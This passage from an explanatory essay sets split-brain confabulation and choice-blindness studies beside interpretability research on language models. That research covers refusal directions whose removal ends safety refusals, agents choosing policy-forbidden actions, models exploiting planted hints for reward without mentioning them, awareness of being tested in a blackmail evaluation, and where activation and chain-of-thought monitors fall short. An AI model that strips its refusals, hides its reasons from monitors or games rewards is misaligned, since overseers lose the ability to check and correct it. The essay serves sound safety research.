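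Other rows are less convincing. BT named four of five objects correctly and is classed as connected, while NR named three and is classed as disconnected, so a difference of one object separates the two classifications. The 20% chance level also assumes that patients already knew the five possible objects and were choosing among them. If they weren't, guesses would be right less than 20% of the time, and NR's three correct answers would be harder to attribute to luck.

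NR had no trouble with the blocks and made only one error with gestures, despite a complete section. His family said he had practised similar block tasks in rehabilitation, and he may also have had some language and spatial ability in both hemispheres before the operation. For TJ and LJ, the differences between the hands on these two tasks were not statistically significant, partly because the researchers stopped some tests early to spare the patients frustration.

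TJ also provided a new example of the interpreter. When an object was in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, yet she could accurately point out touches on that hand with the same hand. Later, she struggled to arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand and said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues call this an anecdote, but it is useful because, unlike in the shovel story, TJ was explaining a failure in front of her and could see the blocks. Her explanation could therefore be at least partly checked, though it is not clear what her left hemisphere knew about the cause of the difficulty.

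Brain scans of the same group gave matching results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while people rested. They compared four patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and two whose corpus callosum had been partly cut with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025). One of the two partly cut patients had about 62% of the corpus callosum left, and the other, BT, had about 10%.

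In the four complete cases, coordination between the hemispheres fell sharply and most networks stayed largely on one side. In both partial cases, the pattern looked almost the same as in healthy people, even in networks for attention and higher-order thought, which the fibres of the splenium were not thought to connect.

Synchronised activity does not prove that two regions are communicating, because both may be responding to the same input. A follow-up study of eight patients, *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2026), found that watching a film increased the apparent connection between the hemispheres well beyond the regions for sensation and movement. This problem matters less for BT's original scan because he was at rest, and his normal behaviour also makes shared input an unlikely explanation. But even at rest,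 some sensory and movement networks had looked connected in the complete patients, who failed the bedside tests. The scans alone would therefore be weak evidence of communication between the hemispheres.

The researchers think BT can do this because his brain rerouted its traffic through the remaining fibres, and Miller says they found signs of unusual routes running from front to back. But nobody tested BT until 70 months after his operation. He showed no disconnection then, or in the full set of tests at about 87 months, so he may have recovered gradually or never had a disconnection.

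Earlier cases support recovery over time as the explanation. Some patients with only the splenium left showed losses outside vision when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery. But those patients may have had fewer fibres left, possibly too few for the brain to reorganise. The comparison patients in Germany had also had less time to recover than BT, as they were tested 6, 26 and 34 months after surgery. Bekir and colleagues point out that the smaller connections below the cortex were intact in all four patients, yet only BT was normal. This suggests that the splenium made the difference, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of BT's extra years since surgery.

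BT's case still shows that the harm from disconnection need not be proportional to the number of fibres cut. The splenium also has fibres to the temporal lobes, so the information that crosses might be more abstract than raw sensation, such as the idea of a spoon. The tests covered perception, naming and simple commands, but not whether BT gives accurate reasons for his actions or whether one hemisphere can restrain an action that the other has started.

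### Whether healthy people do the same

Gazzaniga thinks the interpreter operates in everyone, and that surgery only makes it easier to observe. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a related argument about healthy people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

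Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead explain them using ordinary theories about why anyone would make such a choice. Their explanations are correct when those theories happen to be correct.

Ben Newell and David Shanks object that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. If shoppers looked from left to right and favoured the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they were judging quality, and the order only influenced the result. They would still have been wrong that one pair was better, but perhaps right that they were choosing by quality, which would make their denials less foolish than they sound.

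Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a cleverer test in 2005, in which they could be sure that an explanation was wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included switches they only later said they had noticed. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

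Many people defended a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually picked wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

Later studies found something similar outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, Hall and colleagues switched the jam or tea that shoppers had said they preferred, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In a survey on moral questions, the team secretly reversed the wording of two statements that each person had already rated. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals.

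Some of this may have innocent explanations. A participant may notice a switch and be too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. The choices also had no consequences, and a person who barely preferred one face to the other had little to remember. The man who mentioned the earrings may like earrings. His remark was false as an account of his earlier choice, but he may have thought he was being asked what was attractive about the photograph in his hand.

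Unlike the patient with the shovel, these people had seen both photographs, so they had received the information needed to catch the error. They might have forgotten it before anyone asked, in which case the problem would again be missing information. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested something close to this in 2013. They repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. The guidance may have made them examine the photographs more carefully, but the result also suggests that many people still had the memory they needed and had not compared it with the picture in front of them.

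## Experiments inside language models: how refusal is encoded

In the face-switching experiments, researchers could not directly check whether participants still had the memory they needed. With a language model, researchers can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers and see what happens to its output. They have used this access to study whether safety training gives a model a distinct part for restraint.

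These experiments require access to a model's weights, so nearly all of them use open models, whose developers publish the weights. The models below have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The leading closed models are more capable and may be organised differently.

### From one refusal direction to many

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers erased the activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless requests too. One model, asked about the physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

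That study treated all harmful requests as one class. Models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, that need abilities they lack, or that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always score close to 0, so most of these directions are distinct but clearly related.

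The researchers then steered the models by adding activity along a chosen direction while the models ran. They used a set of prompts, exactly half of which the unsteered models refused. Steering Gemma-2-9B along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

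Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern with weaker steering. An exception was Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate near 50%. Removing the directions showed larger differences between them. Without the safety direction, models mostly stopped refusing dangerous requests but still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

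To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while many other features were active in only one or a few. Combinations of these features closely matched the original directions, with typical similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. It is less clear what the core features represent. Some were labeled, with help from a language model, as being about harm in one dataset and about the model's limitations in another.

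Refusal is also redundant across a model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the most effective refusal direction is not essential, because directions in the other layers can do the same job. Joad and colleagues cite a study that found "hydra" features, which stay inactive until something suppresses earlier refusal features.

Within a layer, the contributions can be just as scattered. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced refusal in the open model OLMo-3 to its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The most important head supplied about 12% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten supplied 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. Components other than attention heads supplied 38% of the total signal at the point where the model commits to an answer. The direction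 found in 2024 may therefore be where many small contributions add up, and no single component has to produce refusal by itself.

### Whether safety has a part of its own

A function can be spread across many components and still be distinct from everything else the model does. One way to test whether it is distinct is to check when it appears during training. Ai2 has published snapshots of its model OLMo-3 from throughout training, and Reblitz-Richardson used them to compare refusal with the model's representation of moral content, meaning the few directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text.

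The moral directions formed during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and were stable by the end of it. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed the same. The refusal direction formed mostly after pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model was only 0.155, about twice the level in a matched chance comparison, so the pretrained model contained a weak precursor.

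In OLMo-3 the new part was also easy to separate. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. The same kind of intervention on Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal is entangled with moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but not in OLMo-3, even though the two models are similar in size.

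Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They measured how safety training had changed the weights and identified the main directions of that change, which together form a subspace. Then they trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should have disturbed it more than training on mathematics did.

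Both kinds of training overlapped equally with the subspace. Changes inside it were unusually effective, but they made the models better at mathematics as readily as they made them more harmful. The researchers also trained models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material, and tried to filter out the harmful part by discarding changes inside the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and skill at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning. They also found that harmful and helpful prompts produced activity in overlapping regions of activation space.

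This finding and the evidence for a separable refusal direction could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the largest directions of change. Reblitz-Richardson ranked directions in OLMo-3 by how much the model's activations vary along them, and the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth. A direction with so little variation could control refusal and still be missed in a comparison of the largest ones. Refusal is also only one part of safety. A model that gives careful medical advice is using its general knowledge, so it would be surprising if that behavior were encoded separately.

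It is easy to mistake one part of refusal for the whole. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, identified 50 neurons, about 0.014% of the total, that strongly affected whether a reply opened with words such as "Sorry" or "Sure". Silencing them changed the format of 80% of the replies to 520 harmful prompts, but only three replies gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers. The neurons mostly controlled how the model phrased its refusals, and the model usually still decided to refuse when they were silenced.

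Model families differed here too. Silencing the neurons that Liu and colleagues identified reduced a Qwen model's preference for refusal openings by 61% but had no effect in a Gemma model. In Llama, the signal mostly travelled along connections that bypass these neurons. Whether a language model has a distinct refusal part therefore seems to depend on the model.

Most of these methods are linear, meaning they look for straight lines or flat subspaces in the activations or weights. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) examined six models from three families and questioned whether refusal is linear. If part of a constraint is encoded along a curve, or by combinations of features that have no effect individually, a linear search could miss it. This problem especially affects Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result, which rules out only a linear safety subspace.

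### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model could refuse harmful requests because it represents them as harmful, or because training taught it to apologize after certain kinds of text. Early work often treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness, which assumes that the model encodes refusal and harmfulness as the same thing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that language models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Chat software adds a few formatting marks between the user's last word and the model's reply. The researchers recorded activations at the last word of the request and again after these marks. They were most interested in cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

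At the last word of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still looked like other harmful requests. After the formatting marks, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request looked like others that the model accepted. Slides by Zhao and colleagues give a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found the two to be partly distinct when a harmful request is spread over a conversation.

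Steering along either direction makes a model refuse, so refusals alone are not enough to tell whether the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a harmful request calls for a positive answer. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not.

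The researchers concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. Their test does not settle this, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. Their slides show that when the model was asked whether a request to make a bomb was harmful, steering along the refusal direction changed its correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The steering probably promoted negative words whatever the question was, rather than making the model consider bombs harmless. That effect would hide any change in judgement. In the discussion under their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may produce words of refusal more than a decision to decline.

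The effect of the harmfulness direction is also somewhat uncertain. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, steering along this direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter version that matched steering strength and used random directions for comparison. The evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is stronger than the evidence about what each direction causes.

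Reblitz-Richardson investigated what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. He transferred activity from one request to its partner, only along the model's moral directions, and measured how much of the difference in the model's response this reproduced. With 16 directions, the transfer reproduced 66% of the difference in OLMo-3's moral judgement but only 24% of the difference in refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of the moral content that the model uses when asked for its opinion.

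With so few pairs, the true gap between those two figures could be zero. OLMo-3 is also a poor model for studying refusal, since it declined only about 17% of the most severe requests in one set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so refusal in that model drew broadly on moral content. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases, so its decision was evidently not yet fixed when it began to reason.

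In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the harmfulness and refusal signals together in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to strengthen the weak coupling between them. They had found that a model can fail to represent a request as harmful and then represent its own answer as harmful while writing it, too late to stop. Their training therefore raises both signals on harmful requests and replies and lowers both on harmless ones.

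The new training cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen, while general ability stayed about the same. Ordinary safety training on the same examples cut the rates to 16% on Llama and 26% on Qwen. In one test, Llama originally refused 11% of the harmless prompts, compared with 24% after ordinary training and 3.5% after the new training. Because both methods used the same examples, this comparison is good evidence that the new method itself helped.

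It is weaker evidence that the method created a causal link. The training objective rewards each signal separately and does not require recognition of harm to *cause* refusal, so some of the gain may come from having two stronger signals. The method also did little for one type of disguised request, where the success rate of attacks on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The models hardly represented those requests as harmful, so there was almost no judgement of harm to connect to refusal. Chua and colleagues report that further training on about 160 harmful examples could undo the protection.

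### Judging an action and taking it

Refusal concerns what a model writes, but an agent also chooses actions. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's judgement of an action affects that choice. They wrote simulated workplace scenarios that gave a model a task, some facts, a policy and a set of tools. In one version of each scenario, the model judged a proposed action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action from several possible tool calls.

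The main tests used 60 scenarios that the researchers had not used to find their steering directions. In each, the tools could carry out the proposed action but the policy forbade it. Qwen3-32B correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it in 16 of the 60 scenarios. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. On the surface, this resembles the patients with frontal lobe damage who could state a rule while breaking it.

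One possible explanation is that the model loses the relevant information by the time it chooses an action. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the judgement question to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions. They then applied it, without retraining, to activations from the action question. They removed giveaway words such as "BLOCK" from the scenarios and tested the probe on kinds of policy absent from its training data.

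They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen forbidden case a higher danger score than a randomly chosen permitted one. Suppose two forbidden cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two permitted cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The forbidden case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

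The probe reached 0.875 on Qwen, 0.840 on Gemma and 0.756 on Mistral. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer. Even so, much of the information was still present when the model chose its action.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify them if its threshold is wrong. In a separate check on Qwen, a probe ranked every case correctly but classified no better than chance at its original threshold. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 97%. For developers who use probes as checkers, a threshold set on one kind of input may be useless on another.

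A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. A fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle up will not make the car go further. To find out whether something inside a model affects its behaviour, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Chen and colleagues found one direction that pushed the model's judgement towards BLOCK and another that pushed its choice away from the forbidden action. They then steered along each with equal strength and measured the effect on this score:

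preference = ℓ(forbidden action) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative action)

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token that the model gives to an action, and the sum runs over the alternatives. A fall in the score means a weaker preference for the forbidden action. The table shows falls as positive effects, and the ratio is given without its sign.

| Model | AUROC of the probe | Effect of steering the judgement | Effect of steering the action | Ratio |
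|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.875 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.840 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.756 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

Steering the judgement changed the verdict as intended in all three models, but its effect on the action was between 1.0% and 3.6% as large as the effect of steering the action itself. In Gemma, this small effect was in the wrong direction, towards the forbidden action. The ratio between the two effects stayed below 11% at every steering strength the researchers tried.

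This comparison is a little unfair. The researchers chose the other direction because it changed the action, so it was bound to do better than the judgement direction. Comparing the effect of steering the judgement with the effect of steering in a random direction is more informative.

Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the judgement and the action in one continuous text. The words "Safety judgment: BLOCK" came first, and the model later had to choose an action. They steered the model just before the word "BLOCK" but kept the word itself fixed. The steering strongly affected how likely the model was to produce "BLOCK", but in all three models its effect on the later action was indistinguishable from that of random steering.

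Both tests rely on a single direction, but the model might not encode its judgement along one. The researchers therefore also replaced all the activations at one layer, just before the verdict, with those from a matching scenario in which the policy allowed the action. The model's preference between actions hardly changed as long as the written verdict stayed the same. This is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the judgement being linear. But the replacement affected only one layer at one position in the text, and the model may have stored the relevant information elsewhere too.

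They also compared larger sets of 16 directions that affected judgement or action. The two sets overlapped by only 1–3% at the layers where steering the action worked best, compared with about 0.3% for random sets. When they removed the part of the action direction shared with judgement, the action direction worked about as well as before. In a late layer of Gemma the overlap rose to 7%, but steering the action there had almost no effect, so geometric overlap is a poor guide to shared function.

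The experiment used simulated tools, and "safety" meant following the policy in a short scenario, which is simpler than recognising a dangerous action in real work. The researchers measured how much the models preferred each action but did not report how many choices the steering would have reversed. Models trained specifically to check their actions might show much stronger coupling.

The paper's title also slightly overstates the disconnect, because the models did respond to a written verdict. When the researchers put "BLOCK" in the prompt instead of "ALLOW", the preference for the forbidden action fell by 0.132 in Qwen, 0.099 in Gemma and 0.152 in Mistral. These effects are larger than the action-steering effects in the table. In the replacement test on Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the verdict, and when the researchers gave the model the new verdict, its preference between actions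 shifted by a similar amount. In these models, a judgement seems to affect action mainly once it is in the text.

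## Tests of how models explain their own behaviour

A written verdict influences some models more than an unwritten one, so a checker might benefit from reading what the capable model writes. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working at length before answering. This chain of thought, which the user may never see, gives the checker plenty to read. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. A checker that reads only the chain of thought can't detect causes missing from it.

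### Planting a hint

It is usually hard to know what caused an answer, so researchers plant a cause themselves. They put a multiple-choice question to a model, then repeat it with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

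Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The team also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Models that learned through this training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

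Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released around the start of 2026, with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Five of the categories were written remarks, which moved the answer to the planted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

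| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
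| All written hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Sonnet, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. This increase doesn't show that models have become more candid, because Young's hints were blunter, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

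The professor hint shows how much the definition of acknowledgement matters. The phrase search counts any reasoning that mentions the professor, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. If a model writes that a professor favours option C and then gives a chemical argument for C, the phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet 4 may not.

Some of the failures may also be false alarms, because answers can change by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. A sixth hint, which only moved the planted option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance caused as many switches with the "you chose this before" hint, it would account for more than a quarter of that hint's 650 cases.

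The models were most open about the stolen answer key and the automated grader, the hints closest to the misconduct a safety checker looks for. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Those results are encouraging for a checker, but Anthropic found that models that had learned to exploit hints for reward almost never mentioned them.

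A checker also needs access to the model's reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the models could equally have left out the hint to be brief, since the prompt asked for one option out of four and did not ask for reasons.

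### Whether the written steps do any work

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought could omit the hint and still accurately record the steps that led to the answer. A hint such as a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option C more closely, find an argument for it and answer on that basis. Something similar may have happened to the shoppers who chose stockings by quality without noticing that position had influenced them. The objection is sound as a point about faithfulness, though the experiments behind it used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is less useful for a safety checker, which would still need to detect the professor's influence.

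Researchers can change a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes, which avoids having to decide what the reasoning should mention. If corrupting the steps leaves the answer the same, the model was probably not relying on them. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and links the influence of the written steps to the difficulty of the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a related test to 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, to check separately whether the steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient.

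Difficulty plausibly matters because a model can solve easier problems without writing anything down, but on harder ones it has to write out intermediate results, which a checker can read. If so, this protection shrinks as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that problems are harder to catch from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

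### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation it describes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

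The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and to add by whatever method best predicted the next piece of text. Learning this way does not require the explanation to match the method. Like the split-brain patient with the shovel, the model gave a sensible reason that fitted the result but was not its cause. The example is narrow, because addition does not need a safety checker and a model may have better access to its reasons for deleting a file than to its arithmetic.

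### Detecting a planted concept

Conversation alone can't settle whether models have any access to their internal states, since a model trained on human writing can talk convincingly about its thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2025) got round this by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it.

To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. Otherwise, the pattern might simply have made the model say "bread", and the model could have inferred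 from its own words that there had been an injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the patterns were injected at the best strength and in the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The patterns did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

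Another experiment produced behaviour closer to that of the interpreter. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter also planted the activations for "bread" at an earlier point, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Its claim to have meant the word was reasonable, given what the earlier activations contained.

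Later studies mostly confirm that models can detect an injection but cast doubt on how much they know about it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection with no false alarms, and traced the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. Those models could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". "Apple" was also among the most common answers from a version of Claude Opus 4 that reported injections when there had been none, so it looks like a default guess.

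Even the best of these methods would make a poor safety monitor. A method that misses four out of five planted concepts would miss many real ones, and detecting a planted concept in its own activations is a much simpler task for a model than reporting why it chose an action.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also have another model describe the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

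1. The verbaliser receives h, the activations at one point in a text, and writes a short description of them.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activations.

Training adjusts both parts to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activations must contain much of what was in them. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

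fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) ÷ (average squared distance of h from the mean activations)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average error is 0.15 and the average distance from the mean is 0.5, the score is 0.7. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not reward descriptions for being true, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to give them a sensible start. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

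The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched anything that affected the model's output. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the tool's description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, although half is a modest success rate.

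The tool invents details too. Given a passage about Korean history, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool made false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which did not fall as training continued. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

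Those error rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The most useful claims are about what the model represents but doesn't write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. The text can't confirm these, so the researchers tested them indirectly. In ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, descriptions suggested awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model wrote nothing about it. The rate was 4% in ordinary programming sessions. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the measure was tracking something real.

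One evaluation gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The tool, however, detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the output did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even near the passages where the model wrote of its suspicion, the tool's descriptions did not mention it. This was one of the few cases where the researchers had an independent sign of what the tool should find.

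An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers a specific question about activations. It is more convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of the question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

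Simpler tools are less able to produce invented explanations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer and reads out concepts rather than sentences. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the result as preliminary.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that concern about written reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One obstacle is that a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on everything a busy agent does would take too much computation.

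### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

People commonly call a language model's false statements hallucinations, although strictly a hallucination is a false perception rather than a false account. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) propose "confabulation" instead and link the errors to the two hemispheres of the brain. As *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* summarises the argument, weaker monitoring by the right hemisphere lets the left produce fluent stories that do not fit the context.

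Comparing hallucination in language models to confabulation in patients is apt in that both involve fluent statements made without a working check, but it merges two kinds of error. Most so-called hallucinations are false statements about the world, such as an invented court case, rather than about the model's own behaviour. A model that invents a court case is more like an amnesic patient describing a weekend that never happened than like the split-brain patient who made up a reason for choosing a shovel.

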